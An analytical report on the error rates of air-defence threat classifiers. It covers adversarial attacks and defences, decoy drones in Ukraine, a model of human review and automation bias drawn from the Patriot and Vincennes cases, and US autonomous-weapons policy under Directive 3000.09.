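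Most of the available evidence on infrared concerns cameras used to detect people. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports that altered appearance hid people from infrared detectors in data and in physical tests. It also criticises earlier studies for inconsistent evaluation methods, which make their success rates hard to compare. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) used only pedestrians more than 120 pixels tall, whereas a distant missile or drone may cover only a few pixels. These results show that infrared classifiers can be vulnerable, but they give no usable error rate for air defence.

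Many experiments on adversarial attacks count an attack as successful if it works in a single image. An interception system follows a track, and a mistake in one image matters less if the system gets the next ten right. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, cites an experiment in which sustaining an error for six images was much harder than causing it once. But *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that some attacks target the tracking itself and produce long-lasting false tracks or swapped identities. Testers need to measure the error per track under attack, as they do in ordinary conditions.

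### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

One defence is to have the classifier reject any input that differs from its training data by more than a set threshold, instead of assigning it a class. The simplest version rejects inputs for which every class has a low score. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that this often fails because it relies on unknown objects getting low scores, and adversarial images can get high ones.

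A stricter threshold rejects more unfamiliar objects but also more familiar ones, a trade-off like the one between false alarms and misses. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) compared methods that let a model adjust to new data during use, and found that they have difficulty combining accuracy on known classes with rejection of unknown ones.

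Rejecting an object as unfamiliar also doesn't identify it. In a radar test in *GEPC* (2026), images of empty sea counted as familiar and images containing a ship as unfamiliar. In air defence, a new type of missile would be unfamiliar, but so would a weather balloon or a damaged friendly aircraft. The system still needs a rule for rejected tracks. Holding fire lets new threats through, and sending the tracks to a person takes time. If the software rejects 5 per cent of ordinary tracks and 60 arrive in a minute, three need review, which fully occupies one operator who takes 20 seconds for each. An opponent could overload that operator by sending many unfamiliar objects.

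*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measured how well detectors reject altered images when the attacker knows the detector. The researchers used three collections of ordinary images and set each detector to reject about 5 per cent of unaltered images. For each test, they collected 1,000 altered images that had fooled the classifier. When the attack also aimed to evade the detector, four standard detectors caught between 0 and 2.4 per cent of the altered images. A second network, trained on attacks against itself, caught 39 to 47 per cent.

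That is a large improvement, but more than half of the successful attacks still got through. The gain also depended on the type of attack. Against an attack that used a different measure of the size of a change, the new detector caught only 2 to 3 per cent in two of the collections, but 62 per cent in the third. A requirement to "catch adversarial inputs" therefore means little unless it specifies the attacks and how many ordinary inputs the detector may reject.

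### Robust training and its price

Developers can also train the classifier itself on altered examples. In robust training, the software repeatedly searches for a small change to an input that makes the current model err, then adjusts the model to classify the changed input correctly. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three networks that distinguish ten classes of ground target in radar images. The attacker in the test had complete knowledge of the model and altered the image data, not the physical scene.

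| Network after robust training | Accuracy, untouched images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6 per cent | 75.7 per cent |
| AlexNet | 92.3 per cent | 75.4 per cent |
| Two-Stream | 94.8 per cent | 83.8 per cent |

The first network had the lowest error rate on untouched images, at 2.4 per cent, but even after robust training its error rate rose to 24.3 per cent under attack. The third network made one-third fewer errors than the first under attack.

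The benefit of the training is harder to measure, because the published comparison concentrates on making the trained networks smaller and faster. As a rough point of reference, *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that five standard attacks with full knowledge of the model succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on average across eight networks, on the same collection of radar images. The networks differ, and the strength of the attacks may too, so subtracting one result from the other would not reliably show how much the training helped.

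*ARMOR* (2026), an unrelated paper with the same short name, gives a more direct comparison from a physical test, though with ordinary cameras. It examined detectors of cars in aerial images. Under a physical attack, an undefended model had a confidence of 0.01 in a car that was there, compared with 0.38 for a model with ordinary additional training and 0.75 for one with the paper's robust training. The robust model did less well with motion blur, and the researchers suspect this was because its training data lacked blurred cars.

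Robust training usually reduces accuracy somewhat in ordinary conditions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, nearly all matched by type of network. Depending on the test, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. About half of the matches were only approximate; with exact matches, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. Errors on an additional 4 per cent of inputs would far exceed a false alarm limit of 1 in 4,600, or about 0.02 per cent. Mistakes among classes of everyday objects don't translate directly into false alarms, but a force that adopts robust training has to measure its false alarm rate in ordinary conditions again.

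### Testing against an opponent who knows the defence

Defences have often seemed effective until someone designed an attack specifically for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises several cases. Early work by Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could evade all ten detection methods the pair examined. Later researchers got around seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, and another team broke thirteen more from 2018 to 2020. Many of these defences had only made adversarial examples harder to find, and a different search method succeeded.

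*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that informed attackers could substantially bypass existing defences, but that defences using randomness or relying on properties common to all patch attacks held up comparatively well. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the changes it allows for are typically too small for a person to notice, and a decoy or a jammer causes much larger ones.

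A test report can give two results, one for an opponent who knows the model and the defence and one for an opponent who knows neither. The first follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) applies to text and which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it is public. This test may be too pessimistic if the opponent never obtains the model, since secrecy makes many attacks harder. But permission to fire without review should not rest on the second result alone, because nobody can tell when the secret has been lost. Opponents can capture equipment, break into networks or watch how a battery reacts, and in the experiment by Lemeire and colleagues an attack carried over to a network it had not been prepared for.

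Testers who attack the system should be independent of its developers and have time to adapt after each failed attempt. A test that uses a fixed set of old attacks measures only whether the developers have prepared for those attacks.

### One attack on several sensors

Combining sensors makes deception harder. *SoK* notes that if an opponent hides an object from one sensor, another may still detect it. But the review found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system that combined different sensors. The protection is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much it helps.

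Driving research shows that attacks can fool systems that combine several sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a physical object that fooled camera and lidar together, and another that worked against camera, lidar and radar. In a third case, false signals to the lidar alone defeated all eight perception programs tested, including those that also used a camera. Such systems can also be vulnerable to timing errors. When lidar data arrived one frame late, a measure of detection accuracy fell by 88.5 per cent.

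In the earlier example, two sensors each missed 5 per cent of threats and, if their errors were independent, both missed the same threat only 0.25 per cent of the time. If an opponent can hide a threat from both sensors in half of all attempts, the joint miss rate rises to 50 per cent, which is 200 times as high. This increase cannot be predicted from the correlation measured on ordinary days, because the opponent causes the sensors to fail together.

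False objects can make the fused score wrong in the opposite direction. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) tested coordinated deception of a car's camera and lidar, in which both sensors report the same non-existent object in the same place. The software gave the false object high confidence because the sensors agreed. The researchers fed the software the sensor outputs they expected from such an attack instead of carrying it out physically, so the experiment tests only how the software combines evidence.

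With the earlier likelihood ratios, an alarm from both sensors multiplies the odds of a threat by 9,025. If one object in ten is a threat, the software would calculate a 99.9 per cent chance that an object flagged by both sensors is hostile. But if 5 per cent of the non-threats are coordinated false objects, designed by the opponent to convince both sensors, the correct ratio drops to about 18 and the probability to about 67 per cent. The software would still report 99.9 per cent for every object that both sensors flag, including the false ones.

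Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between ordinary and infrared cameras as a sign of deception. This can expose an attack that deceives only one of the cameras, but not an attack that deceives both. Testers therefore need to direct each attack at the whole set of sensors, count the joint errors, and report the results separately for each kind of attack.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

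The war in Ukraine offers more public evidence on decoys than on any other form of deception. Russia sends cheap foam-and-plywood drones, known as Gerbera and Parody, alongside armed Shahed drones to exhaust interceptors and overload detection. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) cites an estimate by the outlet Defence-UA that these decoys made up roughly a third of Russian mass attacks. Soha's *Ukraine nguy cơ mất toàn bộ phòng không*, a second-hand account in Vietnamese, reports that in most cases Ukrainian soldiers have to waste scarce ammunition shooting the decoys down. It also quotes the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat, who said that the tactic seemed to be working.

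None of these accounts gives the number of interceptors fired at decoys. They also don't specify whether rules, a learned model or a person identified the targets, so they contain no error rate for a threat classifier. A crew may even recognise that some of the objects are decoys but still fire because it can't tell which ones.

Firing can be the right decision even when nobody can distinguish decoys from armed drones. Suppose a third of the drones are decoys. A shot that hits with probability *k* then prevents, on average, 2/3 × *k* of the damage that one armed drone would do. Military Times reports that an interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and has an average success rate above 60 per cent. At $5,000 and 60 per cent, a shot is worth its price if an armed drone would do more than $12,500 of damage. A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, so even if it never missed, the damage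 would have to exceed $4.5 million. When stocks are low, each shot also uses up an interceptor that may be needed later.

The success rate is uncertain. The same article reports about 6,300 interceptor sorties in February 2026 and more than 1,500 destroyed drones, or about 24 per cent per sortie. The two success rates may use different denominators, because some sorties may never have reached a target. At 24 per cent, the break-even damage rises from $12,500 to about $31,000.

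Official interception totals include the decoys. From 22 to 28 November 2026, Russia launched more than 1,900 drones and Ukraine stopped nearly 1,600, or 83 per cent, including those suppressed by electronic warfare, according to the General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The rate was 77.4 per cent for 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds and 91 per cent for the rest, which included both conventional Shaheds and decoys. If decoys still made up a third of all the drones launched, they would account for about four-fifths of that second group, and the rate for armed drones would be between 74 and 80 per cent. That one-third estimate dates from March, though, and the share may have changed. The totals also come from a government at war, which has reasons to present its defences favourably.

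Interception rates can shift when an opponent changes how it attacks. When Russia began to use jet-powered drones heavily in July, Ukraine shot down about 40 per cent of them, Ihnat said in UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*. The rate rose to about 60 per cent in August and later reached 85 per cent on some days. These rates depend on weapons as well as identification, but they illustrate how quickly a figure measured against last season's attacks can go out of date.

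A classifier that could separate decoys from armed drones would save many interceptors, but it would also give the opponent a reason to arm some decoys. Ukraine apparently does this already in its attacks on Russia. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* reports that a Ukrainian commander told CNN some of the drones sent as decoys were empty and some carried "a combat load", though it adds that independent verification of such claims is limited. If both sides do this, a classifier could recognise every decoy airframe correctly and still miss a warhead.

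## Whether human review reduces the errors

Human review of each shot is the usual safeguard against a classifier's errors. Review prevents some false engagements but lets some threats through, because a reviewer can reject a correct alarm or take too long to approve one. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how well the reviewer judges alarms and what share of the objects in the sky are threats.

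### What review prevents and what it costs

Let *a* be the software's false alarm rate and *b* its miss rate. Three more numbers describe the reviewer:

- *h* is the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches.
- *v* is the share of correctly flagged threats that the reviewer vetoes by mistake.
- *t* is the share of correctly flagged threats that get through because approval comes too late.

With review, the error rates become:

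- false engagement rate = *a*(1 − *h*)
- miss rate = *b* + (1 − *b*)(*v* + *t*)

Human review can't lower the miss rate, because the reviewer sees only the tracks that the software has flagged.

Suppose that *a* = 0.001, *b* = 0.02, *h* = 0.9, *v* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.05, which are invented values for a good classifier and a good reviewer. Human review then reduces the false engagement rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent but raises the miss rate from 2 to about 7.9 per cent.

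| | 4,000 friendly tracks, 1 threat | 40 friendly tracks, 40 threats |
|---|---|---|
| False engagements without review | 4 | 0.04 |
| False engagements with review | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Misses without review | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Misses with review | 0.08 | 3.2 |

On the quiet day, review prevents 3.6 false engagements and adds about 0.06 misses. In the attack, it prevents about 0.04 false engagements and adds about 2.4 misses. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but the attack involves few friendly aircraft to save and many threats whose engagement review can delay.

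Whether review does more good than harm depends on the firing rule's *F*, the harm from a false engagement, and *M*, the harm from a miss. On the quiet day, review does more good than harm unless a miss is more than about 61 times as bad as a false engagement. In the attack, it does so only if a false engagement is more than about 65 times as bad as a miss. With the earlier figures of 1,000 deaths from a missed ballistic missile and 10 from a false engagement, review would do more harm than good even on the quiet day.

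The assumption that *t* stays at 0.05 during the attack favors human review. If three-quarters of the tracks went unreviewed, as in the earlier review-queue example, about 31 of the 40 threats would get through.

### A reviewer who trusts the software too much

If the reviewer believes nearly everything on the screen, *h* might be 0.2. Review then prevents only 0.8 of the four false engagements on the quiet day, and 0.008 in the attack. If the other values stay the same, it still adds 0.06 misses on the quiet day and 2.4 in the attack. A trusting reviewer would probably also veto fewer real threats and decide faster, so review would add fewer misses than that. But a reviewer who approves everything prevents no false engagements, so any delay can only do harm.

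A high *h* alone doesn't show that a reviewer is good, because a reviewer who vetoes every alarm has an *h* of 1 and also a *v* of 1. A reviewer who vetoes 30 per cent of alarms at random catches, on average, 30 per cent of the false ones without being able to tell false alarms from real ones.

This over-trust is called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can make people act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the system gave no warning.

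More accurate software may make these errors more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of them with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers cut the false alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.0002, and reviewers become so trusting that *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The false engagement rate then rises from 0.01 per cent to 0.016 per cent.

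### Vigilance and training in Patriot crews

Much of the evidence on over-trust in air defence comes from Patriot, which follows programmed rules. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent most of that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents on the 2003 shootdowns, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train and operate.

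Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people who monitor an automated system to stay vigilant. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is hard mental work, and a long run of correct results makes people check less. When something goes wrong, they notice it later and take longer to intervene than if they were controlling the system themselves. On this account, *h* varies with the hour and with recent experience, and a short test with alert operators will overstate it.

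Training and culture made the problem worse. Hawley's 2007 report describes a Patriot culture of "trusting the system without question", in which crews practised fixed routines and had little training in judging doubtful cases. Users still believed the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

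Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. He traces their errors to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. As engineers automated more of the work, the operators' job became whatever the software couldn't handle, and nobody checked carefully whether people could do that job.

After 2003, the Army added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like the shootdowns into its training and taught operators to query the system about a track's label. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that soldiers left these jobs before becoming truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. This is a serious limitation because human review is supposed to be most useful in unusual cases.

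Hawley also describes the opposite mistake, in which operators trust the software too little. During an attack by many ballistic missiles, they may hold it back when a fast response is necessary, which raises *v* and *t*. He therefore accepts a high level of automation for such attacks, in line with the second column of the table above.

This evidence doesn't give a value for *h*, because there is no public count of the false alarms that crews stopped. The two shootdowns are false alarms they failed to stop, so *h* would be zero if they stopped no others and 0.9 if they stopped 18. Hawley's explanation also relies partly on hindsight, and it vindicates his own field, but he described the main dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns.

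### Experiments on identifying aircraft

An experiment can record how people respond to advice that the researchers know is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

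After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had to identify ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could keep or change their answer. They were told that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random.

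Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. If the advice was right about half the time, it contradicted about half of first answers, so participants could have changed as many as 46 per cent of the answers it contradicted. Many had good reason to doubt themselves, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing. Those with no correct practice answers changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

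People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it more than those with the least or the most. In the statistical model, their probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The experiment is better evidence about what makes people follow advice than about how many errors they catch.

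A second experiment gives figures closer to *h*. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the first study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public group. If these results were read directly as values of *h*, they would be about 0.92 for the cadets and 0.82 for the public group.

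A reviewer in a control station could easily do worse than the study participants. The participants identified the aircraft themselves before seeing any advice, whereas a Patriot operator starts with the software's label on the screen. The advice was also wrong often enough to keep them suspicious, and none of them were tired or in danger. However, a trained crew may have some advantages, such as access to flight plans and the radio.

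The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, while this information hardly affected the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training may explain the cadets' better results, but did not test this. The cadets also scored higher in practice, at 77 per cent against 52 per cent, and took part in 2025, three years after the public. They still followed wrong advice less often when the analysis accounted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

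Cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. The study classified 44 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct advice, though it could not distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. Training that raises *h* may therefore leave *v* unchanged.

The paper describes selecting cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are about what one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the totals include cases in which the advice agreed with the first answer, the study overstates how often people rejected correct advice and understates how often they gave way to wrong advice.

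### USS Vincennes, July 1988

A person can also make an error that the system's data do not support. On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Only about four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2025), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents.

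*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) explains that after a battle with Iran in April, President Reagan expanded US ships' authority to use force, allowing them to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. Under the earlier rules, a crew could already fire if it perceived hostile intent towards its own ship.

The Vincennes' Aegis system recorded data that could be compared with the crew's reports. The inquiry found that the crew had misread the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The identification reply in the table comes from the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a less authoritative account.

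| | Recorded data | Crew's report or conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending, possibly to attack |
| Speed | 400 to 475 mph | Fighter-jet speed |
| IFF reply | Mode III, on a civilian code | Mode II, on a code associated with Iranian F-14s |

The first official account repeated some of these errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the inquiry later found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. The crew of another US ship, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society.

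Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and they cite the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting an algorithm's output. Ding supports only the narrower claim that Aegis supplied accurate data, including that the aircraft was climbing. On Ding's account, the crew misread or misreported the data rather than overruling a correct label.

The model of review assumes that a reviewer can only approve or veto alarms, so it leaves out false engagements that people start themselves. People who can order a shot on their own judgement can cause such engagements, as the captain of USS Gettysburg did in 2024. If they wrongly fire at a share *w* of the harmless tracks that the software has not flagged, the false engagement rate becomes *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. With 4,000 friendly tracks, a *w* of 1 in 1,000 adds about four false engagements,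 more than the 3.6 that review prevented.

### Human error or poor design

The official inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concentrated on the crew. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, its first leaked results put the blame on the operators, not Aegis. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported the Pentagon's statement that Rogers and his crew had acted under severe stress. The Navy and Congress also pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people expecting a particular event, such as an Iranian air attack, unconsciously misread or ignore evidence against it.

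Ding argues that this explanation leaves out earlier design decisions. The Aegis display had no indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators in combat had to work it out by comparing altitude readings from different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used an earlier naval system in Vietnam, told Ding that he had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s. RCA's managers objected that the screen had little space, that operators might receive too much information, and that the radar's beam could distort the calculation.

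He traces the missing indicator to the way the Navy bought software. Under the "waterfall" method, developers fix the requirements first and complete each stage before starting the next, so users usually try the system when it is too late to change much. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent its requirements to the Navy and then had one meeting about them, which lasted a few hours. Congress's audit office also found that Aegis crews in tests could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of threats. The office did its interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight did not influence them.

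Another possible explanation is that a crew member asked about an outdated track number. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner the number that USS Sides was using for it, while the airliner's old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received information about an aircraft that was descending. The crew may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the airliner for its altitude. Nobody has established which of these happened, but an alert about changed track numbers would have guarded against the first error, and a clearer display against the second.

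Ding's case is strongest on the problems people had identified before the shootdown. It's weaker on the claim that the missing indicator caused it, because Jaffe was recalling events from decades earlier and his managers' objections were reasonable. An indicator of climb or descent would not have corrected the reported IFF code either. The judgement on USS Sides suggests a correct identification was possible that morning, although its crew may have been under less pressure.

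Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci conceded part of the point when he said that the Navy would modify the displays as well as test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Stress and bad design may both have contributed, since a display that requires mental arithmetic is likely to cause more errors among people under fire. *h* and *w* therefore depend on both the crew and its equipment, and testers who measure them with one display cannot assume the same values for another.

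### When approval is more than a formality

The best argument for human review is that people know things the software does not. A reviewer may have heard on the radio that a damaged aircraft is returning, or may know that the software tends to mislabel aircraft descending on a certain route. Hawley says people with enough time and expertise have to deal with the ambiguous cases that programmed rules handle badly. But the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had poor communications and little time, and approved a wrong label.

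The US military has long required "positive human control" of air defence systems, but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials claim to meet the requirement even when there is little more than "a warm body" at the controls. If that person sees only the software's label and has a few seconds to respond, *h* is likely to be low.

Supporters also argue that human review makes somebody answerable for each shot. Accountability has value apart from the error rates, and the law may require it, but the record of holding people accountable is uneven. Nobody faced disciplinary action after the Vincennes shootdown, and the memorandum approving the inquiry, in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), directed the withdrawal of an administrative censure. Hawley considers the reprimand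 proposed after the F/A-18 shootdown unfair.

Naming a person who approved the shot can also draw attention away from others. Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page inquiry report and none to RCA. It would be fairer to also hold accountable the people who chose the display, the training and the time allowed for review.

Fear of blame may also change how reviewers decide. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. A reviewer who expects to be judged that way has a reason to hold fire when in doubt, which may raise *h* but also *v*. This tradeoff could be worthwhile when threats are few but very harmful during an attack.

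A force can test whether its review is more than a formality by measuring *h*, *v* and *t* in exercises. Testers can insert false alarms and simulated threats without warning the crew, then record which ones the reviewers approve and how long each decision takes. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises", which would also test review better than a scripted drill.

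False alarms should be about as rare in tests as in service, since reviewers who know that half the alarms are false will be unusually suspicious. This makes testing slow, because it takes many alarms to collect enough false ones. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 false alarms, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *h*, the share they catch, runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. The tests should also include tired crews near the end of a long watch, using the displays and radio links they would have in combat.

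## What law and military policy require

The international law of war and the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons both require forces to take care over what they attack, to review weapons before using them and to keep people responsible for the results. Neither requires a person to approve each shot or specifies how often a threat classifier may be wrong.

### Human judgment and testing under Directive 3000.09

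*DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the Department of Defense's policy. It applies to both programmed rules and learned models, with some additional requirements for AI. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is autonomous in automatic mode and semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode.

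Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, identify and rank the targets. The weapon fits the definition whether its operator approves every label on the screen or catches nine out of ten false alarms. The directive addresses this problem indirectly, by requiring training in what the system can and cannot do and displays that trained operators can readily understand. It sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch.

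Every weapon under the directive must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control or a human in the loop. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, a commander who switches a battery to automatic has to predict how the classifier will treat objects that have not yet appeared, which is hard to do responsibly without measured error rates for the local traffic.

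The directive is more specific about testing. Weapons must go through realistic tests and work as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, break off, or seek operator input. If developers change the software after the first full operational test, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for new tests. These requirements support testing under load and deception, but the directive does not set a sufficient number of trials.

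Designers must also minimise failures, including human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. The directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as removing all risk "by never engaging targets". This is the trade-off in the firing rule, but the directive doesn't define an acceptable level or set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It puts an under secretary in charge of research priorities that include setting those thresholds.

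### The exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks

The directive requires most autonomous weapons to have approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel (equipment) in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The installation, ship, vehicle or aircraft being defended must have people in it. Phalanx on a warship and Patriot in automatic mode at an air base appear to qualify.

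The exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing, operator training and a legal review, and officials are supposed to document why it qualifies. Even so, the exemption removes one layer of scrutiny from systems meant to defend against mass attacks, when errors are likely to be most frequent and hardest to measure beforehand.

Whether a weapon qualifies for the exemption depends on its intended use. A battery meant to intercept missiles seems to remain exempt even if its software sometimes mistakes a crewed jet for a missile. The directive allows a networked weapon to be some distance from the installation it protects, but it is unclear whether a system that covers a whole country, such as Golden Dome, provides "local" defence.

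When a weapon requires the senior review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports have often claimed otherwise.

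### Whether a new version has replaced it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by November, so the 2023 text is probably still the latest public version, though the Pentagon could have issued a new one without publishing it. Congress should know about any update, published or not, because a law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to report changes within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

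The memorandum gives some indication of what the update might contain. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended conditions. It also ordered officials to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI in national security, which could make test reports easier to compare. The memorandum sets no figure for reliability or robustness, and it directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

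*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A new threat classifier might then need its own review even if the radar and the missiles stayed the same. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update of the definitions.

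Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to Liang. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Those reports could include the number of false alarms that crews stopped, which is missing for Patriot. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would pass Congress.

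### Faster approval and fewer people to check

While the directive awaited its update, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shortened the approval process for counter-drone weapons. His memo of 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews within ten days after the required information is received, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must issue interim permission when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The Pentagon said the memo did not change the rules for using these weapons in operations.

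Hegseth also ordered officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This is defensible, because a drone that gets through while paperwork is pending does harm. But the memo also instructs commanders to rely on test results that another service or agency has already accepted. A false alarm rate measured in an empty desert is a poor guide to the rate at a base next to a busy airport. The safety of sharing results therefore depends on whether approvers treat a change of surroundings as a material change.

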